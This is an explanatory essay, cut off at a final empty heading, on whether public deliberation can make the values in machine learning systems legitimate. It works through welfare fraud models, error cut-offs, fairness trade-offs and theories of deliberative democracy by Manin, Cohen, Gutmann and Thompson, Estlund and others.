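# Does Public Deliberation Make the Values in Machine Learning Systems Legitimate?

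## What it means for a model's values to be legitimate

A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Governments use models to pick which benefit claims to check, and companies use them to rank job applicants, order social media feeds and answer questions. Whoever builds a model has to settle, on purpose or by default, what it should aim for and which of its mistakes matter most. These are choices about values, and people disagree about them. One proposal is to make them through public deliberation, in which the people a model affects discuss the choices, give each other reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Supporters say this makes the resulting values legitimate.

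### Where values enter a model

Universal Credit is the UK's main welfare benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for an advance on it, and since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to look for fraud among these requests. The barristers' magazine Counsel explains that the model gives each request a risk score and that requests above a threshold go to a member of staff. That employee approves or declines the payment and, according to DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, never sees the score or knows whether the model or a random draw picked the case. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) adds that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, so a flag leads only to a review. DWP is extending the approach with a trial of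 a model that picks Universal Credit claims for checking, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes.

Someone had to choose the target, which is what the model predicts. Here it is the probability that a request is fraudulent, but it could have been the sum of money at risk or the hardship a claimant would suffer if the advance came late. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguish the target from the goal it stands in for. They discuss an American health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system spent less. They point out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs all along, though the case is usually described as a mistake. If cutting costs was the goal, the objection is to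 that goal, and a better proxy would not resolve it.

Analysts no longer always choose the outcome measure themselves. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

A model also learns from labels, the answers attached to past cases. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of earlier requests, and its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an employee went on to deny payment. So "fraud" in practice means what staff judged to be fraud. If staff were harsher on some kinds of claimant, the labels pass that harshness on to the model. Rotterdam used a model to rank its welfare recipients until 2021. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined that model and found that its fraud label covered both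 deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 50 of the applications are fraudulent. A model scores each application from 0 to 1, and the office investigates everyone whose application scores above a threshold.

| | Cut-off at 0.7 | Cut-off at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 30 | 45 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 5 |
| Honest applicants investigated | 10 | 25 |
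| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, so it would be 95% even if nobody were investigated. Both cut-offs produce 30 errors in 1,000 cases, but the lower one catches 15 more frauds and puts 15 more honest people under investigation. Accuracy doesn't help to choose between them because it counts both kinds of error equally.

Choosing between cut-offs requires a judgment about harm. Call the harm of investigating an honest person *f* and the harm of missing a fraud *m*. If the scores are true probabilities, investigating an application with score *p* does less expected harm than leaving it alone when (1 − *p*) × *f* is smaller than *p* × *m*, that is, when *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*). If the two harms are equal, the cut-off should be 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 makes sense only if a wrongful investigation is a little over twice as bad as a missed fraud,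 and 0.4 only if a missed fraud is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful investigation. Rules of this kind are common. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes them in lending, fraud detection and the prevention of breast cancer. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam used a cut-off of 0.56 in a welfare pilot that it later dropped. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss the same trade-off in predicting reoffending. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, because the answer depends on contested social and economic facts that are hard to assess and to apply, such as what prison does to a person's job prospects and mental health.

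Often nobody makes the judgment. Rotterdam referred the top 10% of its ranked list. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food benefits in which reviewers start with the riskiest case and work down until staff time runs out, so the cut-off depends on the budget. If the office hires more staff, more honest people come under review, and no one has to decide whether catching more fraud justifies that.

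The last decision is whether to use a model at all. DWP argues that it must act on fraud and that demanding proof from every claimant would slow everyone down. It reports that the model finds fraud about three times as well as a random sample does, and that honest claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one extra day. A threefold improvement is less impressive than it sounds in the invented example, where 100 investigations would find 15 frauds, put 85 honest people under suspicion and miss 35 other frauds. Overall accuracy would be 88%, worse than investigating nobody. An office might still want such a model, because overall accuracy is not a good reason for or against using one.

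Critics of the real system question whether its gains justify its use. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* gives a figure of about 2,300 correct flags a year, under 0.2% of applications. It also quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who doubts that the tool is proportionate. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports estimated savings of £4.4 million since May 2022.

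### Good reason to accept, and the belief that one has it

People who call a machine learning system legitimate can mean two things. A decision or authority has normative legitimacy if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, even when they disagree with it. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe it is rightful, which researchers measure with surveys or by observing behavior. Value legitimacy is normative legitimacy applied to the values built into a model. A model's values have it if the people affected have good reason to accept decisions based on those values.

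The belief-based sense comes mainly from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber wanted to explain why some regimes are stable, and for that he only needed to know what their subjects believe. Many writers on technology use the word in his sense, sometimes without realizing it. For example, in *Public deliberation could help address AI's legitimacy problem in 2019*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Patel (2019) takes public legitimacy to be broad public support.

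People can support an institution or system without good reason. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because people stop questioning a system once it is part of daily life, a computed score looks objective, and the workings are often a trade secret. DWP withholds the Advances model's architecture, training data and scale of use, so a claimant who approves of the model cannot check these details.

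People can also think a legitimate system illegitimate. A council might have clear legal authority to check claims, work out its cut-off openly with claimants and hear every appeal promptly. If a false rumour that it sells applicants' data then convinces most residents that the system is illegitimate, they are wrong, but the council still has a serious problem.

Some theorists think the distinction between being legitimate and being believed legitimate is too sharp. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people simply believing in it. If Beetham is right, counting the people who approve of a model would not be enough to show that it is legitimate, but a process that changes people's considered beliefs about welfare and fraud could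 change whether it is legitimate as well as whether they think it is.

### Fairness, correctness and trust

Legitimacy in the normative sense is easy to confuse with other good qualities. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, distinguish between who holds power, how they exercise it and for what ends. They argue that a system can be accurate, efficient and fair while the people running it have no right to run it. Similarly, even if you would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, carefully and honestly, and make the friend richer, you would not be entitled to take over the bank account.

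Fairness here concerns how a system treats different people, and a fair system's values may still not be legitimate. DWP's own analysis found that the model flagged some older age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although flags on the older claimants were less likely to be correct. The department said it would retrain the model. Even if the retraining works and the errors fall evenly, a claimant could still ask who decided that the number of wrongful reviews was acceptable. Institutions can also be legitimate while unjust in some respects, as the American political philosopher John Rawls held.

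Legitimacy differs from correctness, which is a property of individual decisions. A lawful and open procedure will sometimes refuse an honest claimant, and an official with no authority may guess right. Legitimacy also differs from trust, which is an expectation about how someone will behave. A person can trust a caseworker to be kind while doubting that she has the right to read their bank statements, or accept a court's ruling as binding while distrusting the judge.

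Researchers disagree about how far to keep these apart. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count a badly chosen target or an unreasoned rule against a system's legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt object that these are faults in how and why someone uses power, and that fixing a list of such faults can give a system unearned approval. They accept that existing lawful powers need no new authorisation, but they worry about new relations of power, such as when an outside firm ends up making policy. By that test, Rotterdam has more to justify than DWP, because it built its model with the consultancy Accenture, while DWP's record lists no third party. But the objection goes too far if it means that a bad target is irrelevant to the person affected. Someone whom a model flags because of a senseless proxy has less reason to accept the result, regardless of who was entitled to build the model.

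### Who was heard, how it was done, how well it works

Political scientists distinguish several grounds on which an authority can claim legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from responding to the people concerned, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Later writers, including Vivien Schmidt, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is open, competent and accountable. All three terms can refer either to legitimacy a decision actually has or to legitimacy people think it has.

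DWP's reasons for keeping the Advances model are mostly about output: the model succeeds in finding fraud, and the delay is short. Some are about throughput, such as the human decision in every case and the yearly statistical check. None is about input, since the department does not cite any part that claimants played in choosing the target or deciding how many wrongful reviews to accept. Supporters propose public deliberation mainly to fill that gap, although a visible and well-run deliberation also adds to throughput, and they often expect it to lead to better decisions.

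### Deliberation and the other ways of asking people

There are several ways to ask the public about the two cut-offs in the table. A survey would collect the opinion each person has at that moment, possibly formed in ten seconds. A vote would count such opinions and adopt the more popular option. In a consultation, the office would publish its plan, invite comments, and then make the decision itself. Most comments would come from people with the time and motive to write. All of these are forms of participation, which covers any involvement from answering a questionnaire to holding a veto.

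Learning from human ratings is a newer method. Companies that build chatbots show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. The welfare office might similarly show residents hundreds of invented cases and fit a cut-off to their responses. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that such methods cannot settle which values a system should have. Someone must still decide whose choices to learn from, and those choices show only what people prefer, which may be mistaken. Gabriel instead proposes looking for fair processes for selecting values.

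Unlike all of these, deliberation requires people to give reasons and listen to other people's before they decide. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with adding up individual preferences. The paper's example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, where officials may care most about accuracy and defendants about false alarms. A poll would count the people on each side, but in a deliberation an official would have to hear why a false alarm matters so much to someone who might be jailed because of one. Shen and colleagues do not assume that everyone will agree in the end. Many deliberations finish with a vote, but by then the discussion may have changed some people's minds.

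A whole country cannot hold such a discussion, so organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group that resembles the population. A citizens' jury might have 12 to 24 members, while a citizens' assembly often has around 100. Organisers usually choose members by a two-stage lottery. They send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and perhaps opinion on the topic. Members meet over several days, question experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a facilitator and write recommendations.

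The lottery keeps out lobbyists and self-appointed spokespeople, and it gives seats to people who would never stand for election. Most people turn the invitation down, though, so the group is still partly self-selected. The lottery can also miss the people a model affects. If 5% of the population has ever asked for a benefit advance, a jury of 24 drawn purely at random has a 29% chance of containing none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for claimants or draw the whole group from among them, but either option is another choice about whose values count.

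Suppose such a jury hears the evidence and chooses the cut-off of 0.4. The office adopts it, and 25 honest people are investigated where there might have been 10. Experiments and surveys can show whether deliberation changes what people accept, such as whether those 25, or the taxpayers who wanted an even tougher rule, are more willing to live with the decision because a jury made it. Whether deliberation changes what they ought to accept is a separate question. Polling the 25 can't settle it, because people don't always accept the decisions they have good reason to accept, or reject only those they have good reason to reject. The answer depends on what the jury knew, who appointed it, whether the office could have ignored it, and whether reasons exchanged among 24 people can bind someone who wasn't there.

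## Why deliberation is thought to make decisions legitimate

When the jury settles on a cut-off of 0.4, the office investigates 25 honest people. One of them never met the jurors and would have argued for 0.7. The jury's deliberation changes what she ought to accept only if it gives her a reason to accept the investigation that she wouldn't have if an official had picked the cut-off alone.

Since the 1980s, political philosophers have looked for reasons why deliberation might make decisions legitimate, mostly with laws in mind. Some say a decision is legitimate because free and equal people could have agreed to it. Others say whoever decides owes reasons and a hearing to the people who must live with the result. Still others think large and varied groups tend to find better answers, so even people who lost the argument should accept the outcome. Any of these views could be true even if the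 others are false.

### What free and equal people could agree to

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in the eighteenth century that a law is legitimate when it expresses the general will of the people who live under it. Rousseau expected citizens to consult their own judgment and then vote, without much discussion beforehand. The French political theorist Bernard Manin thought this assumed too much about what citizens already know they want. Manin's essay *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987) argues roughly as follows:

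1. Political decisions are legitimate only if they rest on the free will of the people who must obey them.
2. On most public questions people have no settled will in advance. They know part of the story, and they want things that conflict.
3. They form a will by hearing rival proposals and the objections to each.
4. So legitimacy depends on how people form their wills, and a decision is legitimate if it results from a deliberation open to everyone, including those who still oppose it at the end.

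*Less than meets the eye* (Saward, 2000), a critique of the whole school, quotes Manin as placing the source of legitimacy in "the process of [the will's] formation, that is, deliberation itself". The second premise is easy to believe about cut-offs, because hardly anyone has a view on how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one missed fraud until someone explains why the question comes up.

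The American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a different test in 1989. He held that an outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". The participants are free if only the results of their discussion and the conditions that make it possible constrain them. They reason if they give reasons for their proposals and judge proposals by those reasons alone. They are equal if each has the same standing under the rules and differences in wealth or power don't affect who gets to contribute. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom Google DeepMind's researchers named an AI mediator, similarly held that a norm of any kind is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces to Habermas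 the hope that the "unforced force of the better argument" will prevail over coercion and bargaining power.

Manin's test requires an actual discussion, while Cohen's requires only that people could agree. Suppose the welfare office's analysts chose the 0.4 cut-off in a private meeting, but claimants and taxpayers would have agreed to it after a fair discussion. The cut-off would pass Cohen's test, read literally, but fail Manin's. Saward thinks Cohen derives a great deal of legitimacy from a hypothetical discussion, and traces this approach to John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

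Cohen meant the ideal as a pattern for real institutions. Peter, in *Deliberative democracy*, quotes Cohen's description of citizens who regard their basic institutions as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for free public deliberation. There is also a practical reason to hold the discussion, since nobody can be sure what claimants would accept without asking them, and an office that guesses will probably assume they agree with what it already wants.

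People often still disagree after deliberating. Cohen admits that this could happen even under ideal conditions, and that the participants would then have to vote. Saward uses this admission to pose a dilemma about whether a decision can be democratically legitimate without a fair popular vote. If deliberative theorists say it can't, then deliberation isn't the main source of legitimacy. If they say it can, it's hard to see what is democratic about their theory.

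Manin's argument never required unanimity, so he could answer that a majority after discussion shows which side had the stronger arguments. But Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, explains that "stronger" here is an empirical term and doesn't imply that the arguments are correct. If the stronger arguments are the ones that convinced more people, this comes close to saying that the majority won because it was the majority. Manin seems to have seen the problem. According to Niesen, he held by the end of his career that majority rule doesn't follow from deliberation as such, and that whether to use it depends on what the deliberation is for.

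Cohen has a better answer. He argues that people who have tried to find reasons acceptable to everyone will vote differently from people who haven't. A jury might start with four proposals. One depends on the belief that most claimants cheat, and the jury drops it when somebody reads out the figures. Another is to check nobody, which no juror can defend to taxpayers. The jury then votes between the remaining two, 0.4 and 0.7, and chooses 0.4. That rule has survived criticism from people in the same position as the woman under investigation, and has won a fair vote against the one she preferred. Nobody can claim that she agreed to it, or even that she would have, so she has a weaker reason to accept it than agreement would give her, but a stronger one than an official's guess would. As Saward would point out, part of that reason comes from the vote rather than the deliberation.

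Saward also argues that legitimacy must come in degrees, because real deliberations fall short of the ideal by varying amounts. They can also fall short in many ways, including how many people took part, over what period, and whether anyone had to change their mind. Five such questions with four possible grades each would give 1,024 combinations, with no agreed way of ranking them. Saward concludes that claims about deliberative legitimacy become unworkable. That seems too quick, since trials also vary in fairness along many dimensions, and anyone can see that a trial without a defence lawyer is worse than the same trial with one. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that a model's values are legitimate just because people held a deliberation about them.

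### Reasons for the people who lose

The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004) that a decision that binds people needs a justification they can examine, whether or not they end up agreeing with it. They begin with the fact that people in government make decisions for others. They add the moral premise that people are autonomous agents who take part in governing their society, and that it is wrong to treat anyone merely as an object of legislation. So an official can't impose a policy just because she knows it is the best one. She must justify it to the people who will live with it, using principles that nobody looking for fair terms of cooperation could reasonably reject.

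People must also be able to follow the justification and answer it. Gutmann and Thompson let officials rely on experts if the experts explain the basis for their conclusions in terms citizens can understand, and if citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or other experts with a motive to find their mistakes. They also allow some secrecy if there are good reasons for it and people can challenge the evidence later. A welfare office could therefore hide a model's exact inputs from fraudsters and still meet the standard, but it would have to say why it was hiding them, explain what the model was for, and let somebody outside the office check the model.

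Their main example resembles a dispute over a model. In the early 1990s Oregon could not afford to cover every treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. A state commission used a formula to rank several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by weighing costs against benefits, and the budget determined how far down the list funding would go, much as in Rotterdam. The formula ranked capping a tooth far above removing an appendix, because expensive treatments and rare conditions scored badly even when lives depended on treatment. After a public outcry the commission held community meetings, revised the list and invited more comment. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money.

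Most observers thought the new list was better. But Gutmann and Thompson hold that the meetings had value apart from any improvement, because the commissioners showed respect for the people of Oregon by exchanging views before deciding. They would not have shown that respect if they had come up with an excellent list in private. On this argument, unlike the one about agreement, the claimant whom the office investigates can have received her due even if nothing she heard persuaded her.

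Gutmann and Thompson think that results matter too. They write that a process that generally produced bad decisions would hardly express respect, so their argument allows for occasional bad results but not a long run of them. They also hold that a decision binds for now, but that citizens, including those who lost, keep the right to criticise it and try to change it later.

In the Oregon case, the poor patients who depended on the list were largely absent from the meetings. Gutmann and Thompson call this a glaring defect and say such patients should have better representation in future. On their own premises, the failure is more serious than poor organisation, because these patients were the people the commission owed a hearing. Better-off residents showed public spirit in discussing a list that did not apply to them, but showing those residents respect did not meet officials' obligation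 to the patients.

People who are included in a deliberation may still not be listened to. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that people listen more readily to some speakers than to others, however good the arguments are. Part of her evidence was that on American juries, men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more and become forepersons more often. The philosopher Iris Marion Young added that the accepted way of deliberating is itself unequal, because calm, general, well-ordered argument is a skill that some people learn at school and at work, and listeners easily mistake it for reason itself. Deveaux reports in *Deliberative Democracy and Multiculturalism* (2017) that critics similarly accuse deliberative democrats of including cultural and religious minorities on unjust terms.

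In a jury on welfare checks, a claimant might say that her children ate at her sister's for a week while she waited for her money. An analyst might reply that the median delay for an honest claimant is one day. Both can be true, and her account shows what the median leaves out, but jurors may well treat the median as evidence and her account as an anecdote. This is a serious problem for Gutmann and Thompson in particular. If deliberation matters because it expresses respect, a meeting that ignores some of its members expresses disrespect, and it also lets the organisers say that everybody had a turn.

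Sanders and Young both wanted to broaden what counts as a contribution to deliberation. Sanders wanted room for testimony, in which people describe their own lives without having to present their case as the common good. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Manin, by contrast, did not count displays of emotion as deliberation, Niesen reports. He preferred set debates between opposed speakers in front of an audience, which then votes. Manin argued that hearing the case for and against a decision treats the minority with respect. His format spares shy people from performing, but it also limits most people to listening and voting.

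Removing signs of status would probably not be enough. Anthis and colleagues ran almost 6,000 text discussions between AI agents, in which each agent used an alias and spoke for an invented person. Agents told to write at greater length or to be less cooperative pulled the group's decision further towards the person they spoke for.

On power, Cohen says that the ideal leaves out inequality on purpose (*Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, 2009), but he accepts that gross inequality undermines deliberation in practice. Gutmann and Thompson argue that polls and votes do worse than deliberation because they take preferences as given and so accept the existing distribution of power. This is only partly right, because a secret ballot gives the claimant's vote the same weight as the analyst's. Conversation doesn't ensure that equality, which is a good reason to end deliberations with a secret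 ballot.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter has pointed out a dilemma in requiring people to be equal before they deliberate. If people need education, money and free time to take part as equals, and equal participation is a condition of legitimacy, then society has to settle how to distribute those things before it can deliberate legitimately. Yet their distribution is among the questions people most want to deliberate about. If the conditions are weaker, more questions stay open, but people with more of these advantages have more say over the answers. In practice, organisers compromise. They can pay members, provide childcare and train facilitators, but they can't make a claimant and a civil servant equals before the deliberation starts.

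### Whether a crowd judges better than an official

Deliberation would have a different kind of authority if it tended to produce better decisions. The American philosopher David Estlund observes that tossing a coin is a fair way to decide, in that it favours nobody, but no one wants to make laws that way. People evidently want a procedure that is likely to get things right. He also argues that knowing the right answer doesn't entitle anyone to rule, because other people can reasonably deny that the expert is an expert. Under his view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that is acceptable from all reasonable points of view and tends to do better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable in that way.

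Estlund compares this to a criminal trial. A jailer who privately doubts a verdict still shouldn't free the prisoner, because a fair trial tends to find the truth, and its verdict is binding even when it is wrong. If the court had tossed a coin, the jailer's duty would be much less clear. Similarly, outvoted citizens should comply with the decision, but Estlund, unlike Rousseau, doesn't think they must conclude that they were mistaken.

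The best-known argument that large groups are good at finding right answers is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter. For 101 voters, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of the chances that exactly 51 are right, exactly 52, and so on to 101. The chance that exactly *k* voters are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101.

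| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem covers the right-hand column as well as the middle one. If most people share a prejudice about benefit claimants, asking more people makes the wrong answer almost certain.

The 98% is also an average over all the ways such a group's vote might split, whereas a loser knows the actual count. If both options seemed equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) raised to the power of the winning margin. A split of 60 to 41 gives odds of more than 2,000 to 1. A split of 51 to 50 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, the same as asking one person, so a narrow loss gives the loser little evidence of being wrong.

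The assumption of independence looks like a bad fit for deliberation, since the purpose of deliberating is for people to influence each other. Suppose that discussion sorts the 101 voters into three camps of 34, 34 and 33, and each camp follows its most persuasive member. Any two camps make a majority, so there are in effect three voters. Even if discussion has raised each leader's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the majority is now right only 84% of the time, down from 98% when all 101 voted independently, although each voter has become more accurate. Discussion is most valuable when people start out with the same mistake. If the voters were each right only 40% of the time at first, three camps with leaders who are right 60% of the time would raise the group's accuracy from 2% to 65%.

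Estlund showed in a 1994 paper that, under certain conditions, voters can defer to opinion leaders and still be statistically independent, which is the kind of independence the theorem requires. But he doesn't rest his case for democracy on the theorem, because too little is known about how accurate real voters are.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes an argument that depends less on counting votes. In *Democratic Reason* (2012) she draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about group problem-solving. Each solver improves a solution until their own method finds nothing better, but someone who looks at the problem differently can often improve it further. The best individual solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so under certain conditions a varied group picked at random does better than a group of the best. In politics nobody knows in advance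 which ways of thinking a problem will need, so Landemore infers that the safest course is to include everyone or, where that is impractical, a random sample.

This could work for a fraud model. Analysts may notice that people who have just moved house trigger many flags, and a claimant can tell them that women leaving violent partners move house in a hurry and ask for advances. But the mathematics depends on the assumption that everybody recognises the best solution once somebody proposes it. Niesen calls this the "oracle assumption" when explaining why Manin distrusted such arguments. It is plausible when the group is missing a fact, but much less so when it must choose between two harms. Anthis and colleagues also cite work by the political theorist Jonathan Benson on how the returns to diversity shrink as problems grow in scope and complexity.

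### Whether there is a right answer to find

Condorcet's voters can be right 60% of the time only if the question has a correct answer. Jurors can be right or wrong about the factual parts of the question about cut-offs, such as how long investigations last and how many people go without food in the meantime. The rest of the question is how much worse it is to investigate an honest person than to miss a fraud, and the theorem applies to that part only if one answer is correct whatever the group decides.

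Some philosophers accept this because they think there are moral facts. Others define a right answer as one that people would reach under ideal conditions, so a real vote is fallible evidence of what an ideal vote would decide. People who think there are only individual preferences here have to reject the theorem. For them, a vote of 60 to 41 shows only that more people wanted 0.4, and adding voters would not make it evidence of a right answer.

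Estlund's argument doesn't require every question to have a single right answer. He points out that nearly everyone counts some outcomes, such as famine and genocide, as disasters, and a procedure can earn some trust by avoiding them. For a fraud model, the equivalent might be a rule that flags everyone with a foreign surname, which most people would call wrong whatever their theory of ethics. A varied jury may be good at catching such rules, but there may be no right choice between 0.4 and 0.5. So the argument from better judgment supports letting a jury veto terrible options more strongly than it supports accepting the jury's choice among tolerable ones.

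Peter thinks that legitimacy doesn't require correct answers. In her book *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009) she argues that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a deliberation among equals that is also fair as an inquiry, meaning that people take each other's contributions seriously and respond to criticism. Nobody has to measure the result against an independent standard, which is an advantage because people who disagree about the decision usually disagree about the standard too. Estlund objects that if only fairness mattered, people could flip a coin instead of deliberating. Peter can answer that her procedure, unlike a coin, responds to people's reasons. But it is hard to explain why responding to reasons matters unless some reasons are better than others, and if some are, it seems that some decisions are too.

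Philosophers who link legitimacy to good results face a different problem: if the educated turned out to govern better, democracy would lose its claim to rule. *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013) raises this objection against a related defence of democracy by Jack Knight and James Johnson. Estlund calls government by the educated "epistocracy" and objects that the educated may share the biases of their class or race. The article replies that someone could correct for demography, and that Estlund seems to concede that epistocracy might then be justified. Estlund also argues that reasonable people will never agree on who the wise are. This argument works fairly well for questions of value but is weaker for technical ones, where the welfare office's analysts probably do know more than a jury about which inputs predict fraud.

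In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Cristina Lafont denies that one has to choose between procedure and result. She holds that the ideal of self-rule requires both that laws are just and that the people who live under them are also their authors. She also argues that having to win everyone's assent pushes decisions towards justice, because a group will resist a proposal that sacrifices it for another. If she is right, leaving claimants out of a deliberation about welfare checks makes it both less respectful and less likely to reach a just result. But the pressure comes from needing their assent, and a jury that decides by majority needs only most of its members, so two claimants among 24 jurors can lose every vote.

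### From laws to models

Several writers have applied these arguments to machine learning. Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) begins with the fact that computer scientists have many definitions of fairness, some of which can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose a fraud model treats two groups of 1,000 applicants the same in one respect, catching 80% of the frauds and flagging 5% of the honest people in each group.

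| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 100 | 20 |
| Frauds flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest people flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 25% |

Honest people in both groups run the same risk of being flagged, which sounds fair, but three out of four flags in group B are wrong, compared with only about one in three in group A. The office could raise the cut-off for group B until flags were equally reliable, but then honest people in the two groups would no longer run equal risks. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no adjustment fixes this if the groups commit fraud at different rates and the model catches some frauds and flags some honest people.

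Wong concludes that choosing a definition of fairness means choosing between values on which reasonable people differ, so it is a political question before it is a technical one. His solution comes from the ethics of health-care rationing, the same problem that Oregon faced. Those in charge should publish the measure they chose and their reasons, which the people affected should be able to accept as relevant. There should also be a way to appeal and revise the choice, and someone should enforce these requirements. Wong's argument is close to Gutmann and Thompson's and, like theirs, has the strength that it doesn't depend on everyone eventually agreeing about fairness.

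Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) builds on the first argument, about what people could accept. Binns considers a bank that refuses someone a loan because of a computed score. The bank can explain how the model works and show that it predicts well, but the applicant can still object that the model uses information a bank should not use. Binns argues that they should settle the dispute by public reason, the idea, made famous by Rawls, that rules binding everyone need a justification that all reasonable citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Neither the bank nor the applicant can therefore appeal to a morality peculiar to them.

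Public reason rules out some justifications but often allows several. Both 0.4 and 0.7 have defences that a reasonable person could accept. A bank or a welfare office could also write a faultless justification without talking to anybody. Deliberation would then be a way to test whether the people affected actually find the reasons acceptable, and perhaps to choose among the options that pass.

Cohen's theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to welfare models because it describes an association whose members govern their own affairs. Claimants and taxpayers in one country already share a government, but a chatbot's users and their teachers, clients and neighbours share very little. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, applies the theory to large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Cooper argues that OpenAI's staff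 could never be as diverse as the societies that use ChatGPT, and that letting users approve or disapprove of single answers is no substitute for discussing how the system should behave and where companies should deploy it. Cooper wants developers to have that discussion with both users and people affected indirectly, such as teachers whose pupils use ChatGPT, but lists working out who the members are among the tasks still to do.

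In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri would solve this by going back to existing political communities. Abiri starts from Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses to train a model to follow a written list of principles. Abiri sees two obstacles to the legitimacy of AI systems. One is the opacity of a system's general rules and of its reasons for particular decisions. The other is that an AI system doesn't belong to any community whose shared norms and arguments could give it authority. Anthropic's published principles make the general rules less opaque, but a private company wrote them, and in Abiri's view the company is therefore asking the public to trust it with political choices.

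Abiri proposes that each jurisdiction write its own AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultation, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train every leading model on it. Special courts would interpret the principles in particular cases. Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that the training method works as its developers say.

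Having the public draft the principles would resolve the complaint that a company chose them, but it wouldn't explain why a model refused a particular request. A principle such as "avoid harm" also doesn't specify how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one dangerous answer. This is again the question of where to set cut-offs, and Abiri's courts would have to decide it case by case.

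Abiri also defines legitimacy by whether people perceive a system as legitimate, though most of the argument is about what would entitle a system to authority. A government could run a popular drafting process, ignore the inconvenient results and still meet that definition. Even in an honest process, most people living under the constitution would have had no part in writing it. Its authority over them would depend on whether the few who did could act for everyone else.

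## Whether a few people's deliberation can authorise a model that affects everyone

Suppose the welfare jury's 24 members heard good evidence and treated each other as equals, and that all of them, including those who voted for 0.7, have good reason to accept the cut-off of 0.4. The woman under investigation still took no part in the discussion. It gives her a reason to accept the cut-off only if the jurors can act for people who weren't there, the organisers drew the jurors from the right public, someone entitled to hand over the decision did so, and the finished model does what the jury decided.

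### Deferring to people who have changed their minds

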